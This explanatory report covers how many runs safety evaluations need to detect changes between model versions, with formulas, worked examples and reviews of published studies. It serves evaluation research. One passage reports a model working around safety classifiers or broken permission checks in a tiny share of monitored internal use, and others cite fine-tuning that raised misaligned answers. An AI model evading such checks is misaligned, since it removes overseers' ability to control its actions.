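# Sample size and statistical power in safety evaluations repeated for every model update

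## What is tested when a model is updated, and what statistical power means

A safety evaluation of a language model consists of a set of questions or tasks (items), a number of attempts by the model at each item (runs), and a rule for scoring the runs. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, applies the rule to decide whether each run shows the behaviour being measured. Developers use these evaluations before a release to estimate how often a model helps with dangerous requests, how often it misbehaves when it works as an agent (taking actions with software tools over many steps), and how well it performs tasks that could help a malicious user cause harm.

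A safety evaluation's result applies to the version of the model that the developer tested. Developers change their models often, so they repeat the evaluation and compare the new percentage with the old one. The percentage also varies by chance, even when the model is the same, and it varies a lot when there are few runs. Statistical power is the probability that a test reports a change of a stated size when that change is real. A test with low power will usually find no change, whether or not the update made the model less safe.

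### Kinds of update

A model update is any change to a deployed model or to the system around it. The obvious case is a new set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Developers save versions of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can test or release any of them. New weights do not always come with a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

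Businesses also train finished models further for uses such as customer service or medical triage. This fine-tuning can change behavior unrelated to its purpose. Among the studies that Kaplan reviews, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety training, and Dickson found that fine-tuning nine open models on insecure computer code raised their rate of misaligned answers nearly tenfold, from 0.07% to 0.68%.

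Some updates aim only to make the model cheaper to run. A developer can store the weights at lower precision, or use fewer of the model's internal sub-networks for each word. *SafeStart* (2026) examines how much using fewer sub-networks reduces safety. Other updates leave the weights alone and change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) or the filters that block certain requests and answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% in August 2026. For software in regulated industries, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes an automatic re-test after any change to the model version, prompt template or retrieval ranking, and after any major update to the documents that the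 system draws on.

The setting in which a model is deployed can affect safety results more than an update to its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the share of harmful requests that each model handled harmlessly. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives harmful-response rates, without a system prompt, of 3.1% for Fable 5 and 5.3% for its successor, Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, the consumer product, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the rates are 0.46% and 0.47%. A developer who tested only the consumer product would have correctly found practically no change in it, while one who tested only the model without a system prompt would have correctly found a clear decline.

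Test settings can also hide a change in a model. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90% of the training data was harmful, but the same weights gave steadily worse answers with reasoning off as the harmful share grew.

A newer model is not always safer than the one it replaces. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families and found that attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models (up 8% and 10%) and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models (down 7% and 5%). The GPT figure combines an 18% rise on multimodal prompts with a 4% fall on text-only prompts, so a text-only test would have wrongly suggested that the newer GPT model was safer.

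### Kinds of safety metric

Most published safety metrics are rates. The most common is the harmful-response rate, the share of runs in which the model gives help it should have withheld. Anthropic measures it with prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and has smaller prompt sets for particular topics, such as 300 requests for help with interfering in elections.

Agent tasks need their own metrics, because a model that refuses to describe a harmful act may still carry it out when it has the tools. The same system card covers 61 malicious coding requests, each run 10 times, and 112 harmful computer-use tasks. Misbehaviour that nobody asked for is usually much rarer. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

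Dangerous-capability metrics measure a model's success at tasks such as exploiting software flaws or running a covert influence campaign. A higher score is worse, and developers often test a variant with reduced safety training so that refusals do not mask ability. These evaluations tend to be long and expensive, so the number of runs is small. For its simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic ran each of two scenarios eight times at each of three difficulty levels.

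### Why a score is an estimate

Two sources of chance can make a score differ from the quantity a developer wants to know. One is the choice of items. The 300 election prompts stand in for all the ways someone might ask for such help, and another 300 would have given a somewhat different score. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set even when the data don't show whether they differ in general.

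The other source is the model, which usually picks each word partly at random and so can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B each prompt 20 times, under varying random seeds and degrees of randomness. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 for only 92.5% of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries. With the randomness turned off, one answer per query exposed harmful output from Llama 3.1 8B on 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the queries, not of the answers, had produced at least one harmful output. For most of these queries, the probability of harm on any one run is small but above zero, and a single run almost never reveals it.

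Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts the two sources into one formula. For n independent items with K runs each,

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

The variance measures how much the score would vary if the developer repeated the evaluation with new items and new runs. Its square root is the standard error. Adding items reduces both the variance from differences between items and the variance from differences between runs on the same item. Adding runs on the same items reduces only the latter, so 610 runs on 61 coding requests give less information than 610 runs on 610 different requests, unless the model's failure rate hardly differs between requests.

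### False alarms, misses and power

Suppose a developer ships an update every two weeks, or 26 a year, and tracks 20 safety metrics. It then makes 520 comparisons a year between an old version and a new one. On one metric, the model gives a harmful response in 1% of runs, and the developer wants to catch any update that raises the rate to 1.5%. That increase would mean 50% more harmful responses, or 5,000 more for every million requests of that kind.

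Suppose the developer makes 500 independent runs with the old version and counts 5 harmful responses, then makes 500 with the new version and counts 8. The measured rate has risen by 0.6 percentage points, from 1.0% to 1.6%, slightly more than the rise the developer fears. This result alone may not justify blocking the release.

Eight harmful responses in 500 runs are not enough to conclude that an update made the model worse, because a model with an unchanged true rate of 1% produces 8 or more about 13% of the time. A low count is not enough to rule out a change either. A model whose true rate has risen to 1.5% produces 5 or fewer harmful responses about 24% of the time, and would look as good as the old one.

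A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. For 5 in 500 it runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, and for 8 in 500 from 0.7% to 3.1%. The most important interval here is for the difference between the versions, which runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 2.0. That range includes both no change and a rise four times as large as the one the developer wants to catch.

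The developer needs a rule for deciding from the counts whether there has been a change, and any rule can lead to two kinds of error. The developer may conclude that there is a change when there is none, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate, or alpha, usually set at 5%. The developer may also fail to detect a real change, with a probability called the miss rate, or beta. Power is one minus the miss rate, and the usual target is 80%. With a fixed number of runs, lowering the false-alarm rate raises the miss rate.

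With 500 runs per version, if the old version gives 5 harmful responses, the new one must give at least 14 for the increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The power to detect a true rise from 1% to 1.5% is therefore only about one in ten. The smallest detectable change, meaning the smallest true difference that the test finds with the chosen power (80% here), is a rise from 1% to roughly 3.7%. Detecting the half-point rise with the same power takes thousands of runs per version.

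Power always refers to a change of a particular size, so an evaluation can be adequate for detecting large changes and nearly useless for detecting small ones. Without a system prompt, the harmful-response rate rose 2.3 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. This is about three times the margin of error that Anthropic's figures imply for the difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On the 300 election prompts, Mythos 5 gave no harmful responses and Mythos 5.1 gave one, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion.

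Small tests have produced apparent findings in research too. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, describes a ten-prompt test on which refusals fell by 10 percentage points between checkpoints, a difference of one prompt. The paper estimates that the smallest change its refusal test could detect with 80% power was about 11 points. It concludes only that any change was smaller than roughly 11 points, and does not claim either that safety eroded or that it held.

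### Three questions that need different tests

The question "Is the new version safe enough to release?" can be interpreted in at least three ways, and a developer who collects data to answer it in one sense may be unable to answer it in the others.

The alarm above tests *whether the metric has changed*. It puts the burden of proof on the claim of harm, so a small evaluation favours release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". This means the test detected no change, but the wider the margin, the larger the change it could have missed.

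A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version is no worse than the old by more than a set margin. It reverses the burden of proof, so the new version passes only if the data rule out a decline larger than the margin. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) works through a case in which the new version is truly 0.20 worse on some score, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases unless it detects harm would release this version about 56% of the time. On the same data, the non-inferiority rule would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

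Whether an update passes then depends heavily on the margin. *SafeStart* fixed its margin at 3 percentage points before generating any responses, which at least prevents anyone from choosing a convenient number afterwards. The counts of 5 and 8 in 500 would pass with that margin, because they rule out a rise of more than about 1.8 points (at one-sided 95% confidence). They would fail with a margin of half a point, but with 500 runs per version, even a new version identical to the old one would fail that margin roughly four times in five. Asking whether any rise is within the margin still seems the better question for a release decision, because doing too few runs then tends to delay the developer's release rather than expose users to undetected harm.

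To test whether the rate of harmful responses is below a fixed limit, the developer needs data only on the new version. If 8 of 500 runs produce harmful responses, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2.9%. That satisfies a limit of 3% but not one of 2%. A new version can comply with the limit and still be worse than the old one, for example if the rate rises from 1% to 1.5% under a 3% limit.

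Comparing two versions of a model can take ten or more times as many prompts as checking one version against a fixed limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have 80% power to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Checking one version against a 1% limit takes only 299 prompts if the model passes only when it gives no harmful responses. A model with a 1% harm rate would then pass less than 5% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still fail about 78% of the time.

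## How many runs it takes to detect a change between two versions

A developer can work out before testing how many items a comparison will need. Miller gives a formula for this, adapted from the way other sciences plan experiments. It applies when the developer runs two versions, A and B, on the same n items, K_A and K_B times per item:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change the developer wants to detect. The z terms depend on how often the developer will accept a false alarm or a miss, and the bracket with ω² and the two σ² terms measures how noisy the comparison is.

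### How the formula is built

For each item, the developer averages each version's runs and subtracts one average from the other. The measured change is the mean of these n differences. Both the choice of items and the variation in the model's answers add noise to it.

The term ω² accounts for the choice of items. It is the variance across items of the true difference between the versions, x_A − x_B, where x_A and x_B are an item's long-run average scores under the two versions. This equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B). If an update raised the probability of a harmful response by the same amount on every item, ω² would be zero, and it wouldn't matter which items the developer had picked. ω² would be large if the update made the model much worse on some items and better on others.

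The terms σ_A² and σ_B² account for answers to the same item varying between runs. Each is the variance of a single run around its item's long-run average, and averaging K runs of each item divides it by K. Dividing the bracket by n gives the variance of the measured change, and the square root of that variance is the standard error.

The z terms come from the two error rates. If the versions are equally good, the measured change exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction only 5% of the time, so a developer who reports only changes beyond that threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the true change equals the threshold, the measured change falls short of it half the time, and the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable change δ is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and squaring both sides and solving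 for n gives Miller's formula.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a published result that falls almost exactly at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The open models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 percentage points on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 10,042 questions. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur 4.9% of the time according to one standard test and 5.4% according to an exact test. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

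In Miller's first example, a developer wants to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The answers do not vary between runs, so both σ² terms are zero, and Miller uses 1/9 for ω². The formula gives 2.80² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. However, the 1/9 is a slip, because Miller assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Those assumptions make ω² equal to 1/12 and the answer about 727 items. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

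The second example fixes the number of items at 198 and calculates the smallest detectable change. With ω² at 1/9 and each σ² at 1/6, that change is 13.2 points if the developer runs each item once and 7.5 points if each is run ten times. Even unlimited runs could not bring it below about 6.6 points, because repeating items does not reduce ω². Using the same 1,980 runs per version on 1,980 different items would lower it to about 4.2 points, but good safety items are often scarce.

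### Which kind of noise is larger

How much repeated runs help depends on how large the noise from varying answers is relative to the noise from the choice of items, which Miller did not measure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the answer noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so pairing cancels much of the item noise. It cannot cancel the answer noise, because the two models' answers vary independently.

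On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The gain can be larger when the two versions are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. When Wang averaged each problem's score over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. The standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the standard error from variation in the answers. With 36 answers per problem,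 the two standard errors would be equal, and a developer could detect changes about a quarter as large as with one answer.

All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the balance between answer noise and item noise may differ in tests that score whether answers are harmful. The balance also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. This supports Miller's advice not to lower the temperature just to make scores steadier. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero removes the answer noise but triples the item noise, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

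A model's results can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 configurations, for 60,000 task runs in all. In each configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature zero did not reduce the spread. Small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change one word early in a run, and the agent may then take a different approach to the problem.

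Bjarnason and colleagues calculate from the typical spread that detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 complete passes through the benchmark per agent (4,500 attempts), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 (18,000 attempts). These figures account only for the answer noise, so this many passes can show only whether one agent is better on these 500 problems. A conclusion about software problems in general would need more problems too.

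### Counting the items that flip

Most safety metrics score each run as either harmful or not harmful, which simplifies the paired comparison. Items that get the same score from both versions add nothing to the difference between the versions' harmful-response rates, so only the items whose scores differ, called flips, matter. If the update has not changed the overall rate, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction. The developer counts the flips and how many went from safe to harmful, then calculates the probability that a fair coin tossed once per flip would give at least that many heads.

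In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) call this the exact one-sided McNemar test, after the statistician who published the original in 1947. They developed it to test whether compressing a model makes it less accurate, but the same calculation works for harmful responses.

Results from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) show how the test works on safety data. The open model Mistral-7B refused 35.6% of 320 harmful prompts before 4-bit compression of its KV cache, the memory in which a model stores the conversation so far, and 33.4% after. Of these prompts, 23 flipped from refusal to compliance and 16 flipped the other way. A fair coin gives at least 23 heads in 39 tosses about 17% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a decline, although the model now complied with a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused.

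Kübler and colleagues also derive the power of the test. For n items, a flip rate f and a true change δ,

power = 1 − Φ(z_α − δ × √(n/f))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × f / δ²

This is Miller's formula for one run per item and a one-sided test. When scores are 0 or 1, the noise term in brackets equals f − δ², which is approximately f when the change is small.

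When Kübler and colleagues pooled all the questions they had put to each model, the smallest statistically significant loss in accuracy was 0.29 points. They found it by compressing the KV cache of Llama 3.3 70B to 8 bits and testing both versions on 20,282 questions. Of the answers, 4.18% flipped, roughly 453 from right to wrong and 394 from wrong to right. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time.

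The paper's abstract says the tests can "confidently" attribute losses of this size to real degradation, which seems a little strong. Pooling all the questions gives the p-value of 0.025, but Fisher's method, another of the paper's three ways of combining benchmarks, gives 0.076. The paper flags a model if any of the three p-values falls below 0.05. This rule could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, though the rate was usually lower in simulations. By the power formula, a test with this many questions would detect a true loss of 0.29 points only about two times in three, and reaching 80% power would take about 31,000 questions. For a different compression of the same model, with the same flip rate but a loss of 0.61 points, the pooled p-value was about 0.00001.

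### The running example

The developer in the running example wants to detect a rise in the harmful-response rate from 1% to 1.5%. Only increases should raise an alarm, so a one-sided test is appropriate, and the 5% significance threshold drops from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645. This reduces the squared sum of the z terms from 7.85 to 6.18, so the test needs about a fifth fewer items.

Suppose first that the developer draws a separate random set of items for each version. The two versions' variances add up to 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985, or about 0.0247. The developer then needs 6.18 × 0.0247 / 0.005², or about 6,100 items per version.

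If both versions get the same items and 1.5% of the results flip (1% from safe to harmful and 0.5% the other way), the number needed falls to 6.18 × 0.015 / 0.005², or about 3,700 items. The developer would expect about 56 flips, and the test would show a decline if at least 35 of the 56 were from safe to harmful. A developer that has kept the old version's results on these items only needs to run the new version.

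The developer needs about 14,800 items to detect a rise of a quarter of a point instead of half a point at the same flip rate. Halving the detectable change roughly quadruples the number of items, because the formula divides by δ squared.

The developer won't know the flip rate in advance but can estimate it from an earlier pair of versions. A rule of thumb from Wang's data is that the variance of the paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), where p is a model's average score. If the rule holds for harmful responses, harmful-response rates of 1% to 1.5% imply a flip rate of about 1% to 1.5%.

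The number of items needed can vary widely. At one extreme, each version always gives the same response to the same item, and the new version is harmful on all the old harmful items plus another 0.5% of items. Every flip is then for the worse, and about 1,300 items are enough, but running them more than once adds no information. At the other extreme, every item has the same 1% chance of a harmful response, rising to 1.5% in the new version. The flip rate is then about 2.5% and pairing doesn't help, but running 610 items ten times each is as good as running 6,100 items once. Real models probably lie in between, since the chance of a harmful response differs from prompt to prompt.

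Flips sometimes go almost entirely in one direction. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) includes a case in which the uncompressed version of the small model Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with harmful requests, so hardly any items could flip from harmful to safe. Compliance rose only slightly in absolute terms after compression, but the increase was still significant after a correction for multiple tests.

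Pairing reduces the required sample size by a factor of about 1.6 in the running example. In Kotawala's reanalysis of 40 comparisons between open models, the median reduction was a factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula actually assumes pairing.) Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that can mistakenly halve the sample size. If two models' scores have correlation ρ, multiplying an unpaired sample size by 1 − ρ gives roughly the paired one, but only if the unpaired figure includes the variance of both models. Leaving out one model's variance gives 515 items in Kotawala's example, when the correct number is 1,028. A test with 515 items would have a power of about 51% instead of the intended 80%, so it would miss the difference about half the time.

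### Why small updates are cheaper to compare

The required number of items is proportional to the flip rate, and small updates tend to flip fewer items than large ones. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3% of its scores flipped. Changing only the hardware or the software that ran the model flipped up to 2.8%. Most 8-bit compressions flipped between 3% and 9%, and working 4-bit compressions flipped 11% to 13%.

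New releases change more results. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open models in which the newer one was 4 to 20 points more accurate on average. Depending on the pair, the newer model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 HumanEval problems that its predecessor had solved, and 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 on MBPP, a larger set of programming problems. The total flip rates were higher because the newer models also solved many problems that the older ones had failed.

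Although the test uses only the flips, more flips make a given change harder to detect because the change becomes a smaller share of them. Suppose the harmful-response rate rises by half a point. If 1.5% of items flip, two thirds of the flips are for the worse, and it takes about 56 flips to distinguish that from an even split. If 12% of items flip, only 52% of the flips are for the worse, and it takes more than 3,500 flips.

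The table gives the number of items needed for a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, with each item run once on each version. These numbers apply to independent items, and sets of similar prompts need more.

| Change to detect | 1.5% of items flip | 4% of items flip | 12% of items flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 14,800 | 39,600 | 118,700 |
| 0.5 points | 3,700 | 9,900 | 29,700 |
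| 1 point | 930 | 2,500 | 7,400 |

The flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two versions' harmful-response rates, so the columns for higher flip rates apply only to more common behaviours. A developer can save runs by dropping items that never flip, because they add no information.

A high flip rate does not by itself mean that a model has got worse. Two 8-bit compressions of Llama 3.1 8B flipped almost the same share of scores, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first left accuracy practically unchanged while the second reduced it by 0.79 points. A safety score can also change when the same model is rerun. *SafeStart* reran unmodified models on 472 harmful requests, changing only the order of the prompts. The rate of harmful responses changed by as much as 2.75 points net, or 13 requests, even though the models always chose the most likely next word. A developer who tested an update only once could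 mistake a change of that size for an effect of the update.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Even a test with 3,700 items misses a real rise from 1% to 1.5% one time in five, and smaller tests miss it more often. A developer who wanted to find "no significant difference" could therefore make that result more likely by using fewer items.

The non-inferiority test avoids this by swapping the two hypotheses. It assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a new model has other advantages, such as lower cost, and only has to be not meaningfully worse than the model it replaces. This is the case for many updates to deployed models.

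To run the test, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured rise in the harmful-response rate and passes the new version only if the sum is below the margin. A version that is worse by exactly the margin then passes 5% of the time.

If the new version is truly as good as the old one, the sample-size formula stays the same, with the margin in place of δ. At a flip rate of 4%, close to that of the compressed Llama 3.3 70B, an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing with about 2,500 items for a 1-point margin, or about 9,900 for a half-point margin. If the new version is really half a point worse, an 80% chance of passing a 1-point margin also takes about 9,900 items, because the true difference is only half a point from the margin. If it is half a point better, about 1,100 items are enough.

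### Choosing the margin

*Beyond Point Estimates* advises using knowledge of the subject to set the margin, so that smaller differences have no practical importance. For a safety metric, this means deciding how much additional harm is acceptable, which is not a statistical question. A rise of half a point might be tolerable for mild rudeness but not for help with weapons.

The old version's rate also matters, because a rise of 1 point is a small relative change from 30% but doubles a rate of 1%. SafeStart's margin of 3 points would let a 1% rate quadruple. Even if a margin seems acceptable for one update, losses within it can add up to a large one over many updates.

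The number of available prompts limits how small the margin can be. With 472 prompts and a 3-point margin, an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing only if no more than about 7% of the prompts flip. With a 1-point margin, fewer than 1% can flip. A developer with few prompts might widen the margin until the test becomes practical, but the margin would then reflect the budget rather than how much harm is acceptable. It would be more honest to report that the test cannot settle the question.

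### Who should bear the burden of proof

With 3,700 items and a flip rate of 1.5%, the standard error in the running example is about 0.2 points. The ordinary test flags the new version if the measured rise exceeds 0.33 points. The non-inferiority test with a half-point margin passes it if the measured rise is below 0.17 points. Between those values, the data show neither that the new version is worse nor that it is acceptable. The release then depends on whether the rule requires evidence that the version is acceptable or only a lack of evidence that it is worse.

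A failed non-inferiority test is not proof of harm. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a study of models that lose old skills as they learn new ones, warns of its own non-inferiority results that "Not established does not mean demonstrated harm." In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) avoid the problem by testing until the evidence shows that an update is an improvement, a decline, or a change too small to matter. This requires a method designed for repeated looks at the data, since adding runs to an ordinary test until it passes would raise its error rate.

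The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the new version is that the developer chooses the number of runs and benefits from the release, while users and third parties suffer most of the harm if the test misses something. Under a non-inferiority rule, the developer has a reason to test more.

The counterargument is that delaying an update can also harm users, because the update may fix a security flaw or reduce some other kind of harm. A strict rule can also block almost every update. In one experiment in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, further training raised a model's average accuracy, but every candidate it produced failed a rule that required no meaningful loss on any part of the data, so the old model stayed in place each time.

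Whether the ordinary test or the non-inferiority test is better depends on how common harmful updates are and how serious each kind of error is. Suppose one update in 20 raises the harmful-response rate from 1% to 1.5%, the others change nothing, and the developer tests each update with 3,700 items. Out of 400 updates, 20 are harmful. The ordinary test lets 4 of these through and stops 19 harmless updates. The non-inferiority test lets 1 through and stops 76 harmless updates. It prevents three more harmful releases but delays 57 more harmless updates, or 19 for each harmful release prevented.

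Accepting 19 needless delays to prevent one harmful release is worthwhile if the release would do more than 19 times as much damage as a needless delay. It probably would for a metric that tracks serious harm, on a model that handles millions of relevant requests, particularly if a delay means only another round of testing. For a minor metric it may not, and an ordinary alarm would be more sensible. If one update in five were harmful, there would be four needless delays for each harmful release prevented.

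The choice between the two tests matters less with more runs. With about 6,500 items, the developer can keep both error rates at 5%. Both tests then give the same rule, which is to release the new version if the measured rise is less than a quarter of a point.

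## How many clean runs it takes to show that a dangerous behaviour is rare

The most dangerous behaviours may not appear in any test run of either the old version or the new one, which leaves the developer no rates to compare. The developer can still calculate how high the true rate could be after n clean runs (runs without the behaviour).

### The upper limit from zero failures

Suppose a model shows the behaviour in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

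(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

Establishing an upper limit of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. With very few runs, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact formula gives limits too high to be of much use. Anthropic ran each simulated influence campaign eight times at each difficulty level, and eight clean runs would rule out only rates above 31%.

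One failure, compared with none, raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate by more than half. If Anthropic's 300 election prompts count as independent runs, the upper limit is 1.0% for Mythos 5, which had no failures, and 1.6% for Mythos 5.1, which had one. The table shows how many runs a developer needs for a given upper limit, depending on how many fail.

| Upper limit | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
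|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,740 | 7,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 77,500 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 474,000 | 775,000 |

These numbers hold only if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance. A developer who plans 299 runs but adds 174 more runs after seeing exactly one failure would pass a model with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests correct this error.

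A test that allows no failures often rejects models whose true failure rate is below the 1% limit. To have an 80% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, a model needs a true rate of about 0.075%, a thirteenth of the limit. If the developer instead makes 773 runs and allows up to three failures, a model with a rate of 0.5% is rejected 54% of the time instead of 78%, while a model with a rate of 1% is as likely to be rejected as before.

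### What a clean result is worth as evidence

An upper limit does not show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the model has a high harm rate, divided by the probability of a clean result if it has a lower one. Kaur sets the lower rate at half the higher, since safety reports most often claim an improvement of that size. If the higher rate is p,

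likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test with no harmful responses at the higher of two candidate rates, divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the developer initially considered the two rates equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

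For any number of runs, there is therefore a harm rate below which a clean result provides little information. For 100,000 runs, Kaur puts this rate at about 1.4 in 100,000, counting a result as informative if it at least halves the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. A model with a harm rate of 1.4 in 100,000 completes all the runs cleanly 25% of the time, and a model with half that rate does so 50% of the time. At lower rates, the two probabilities are closer together.

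Kaur also compares finding no harmful responses with finding one. The table shows how much each result changes the odds that the model has the higher of the two rates, calculated from the paper's figures for 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | No harmful response | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
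| 0.1% and 0.05% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.95 |

Kaur correctly concludes that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, the clean sheet is stronger evidence than the single failure. This is easy to misread, because in the top two rows the single failure is also evidence of safety. A model with the higher rate would probably have failed more often. The band in which the failure counts against the model but the clean sheet outweighs it is narrow, from about 0.13% to 0.27%. A harmful response that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of producing it, and no number of clean runs can rule out that capability.

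### How firm the boundary is

The figure of 1.4 in 100,000 depends on three choices, one of which is the threshold. Halving the odds is a weak standard for a catastrophic harm, and Kaur shows how to derive a stricter one from how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the clean result must divide the odds by 100. The boundary for 100,000 runs then rises to about 9 in 100,000.

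The ceiling of 100,000 runs is also debatable. It is optimistic for long agent tasks, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* collected more than 3 million answers from each of five small open models. With 3 million independent runs, the boundary would be about 1 in 2 million. Those answers came from only 313 queries, though, so they aren't 3 million independent tests of how a model handles harmful requests in general.

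The choice of the two rates matters most for model updates. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100,000 from half that rate takes a very large number of runs, but a developer testing an update may mainly be worried about a much larger change. If an update raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A benchmark too small to certify a model as safe can therefore still detect a large regression.

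### Eight test suites

Kaur calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts). At a harm rate of 8%, half the suites had adequate power.

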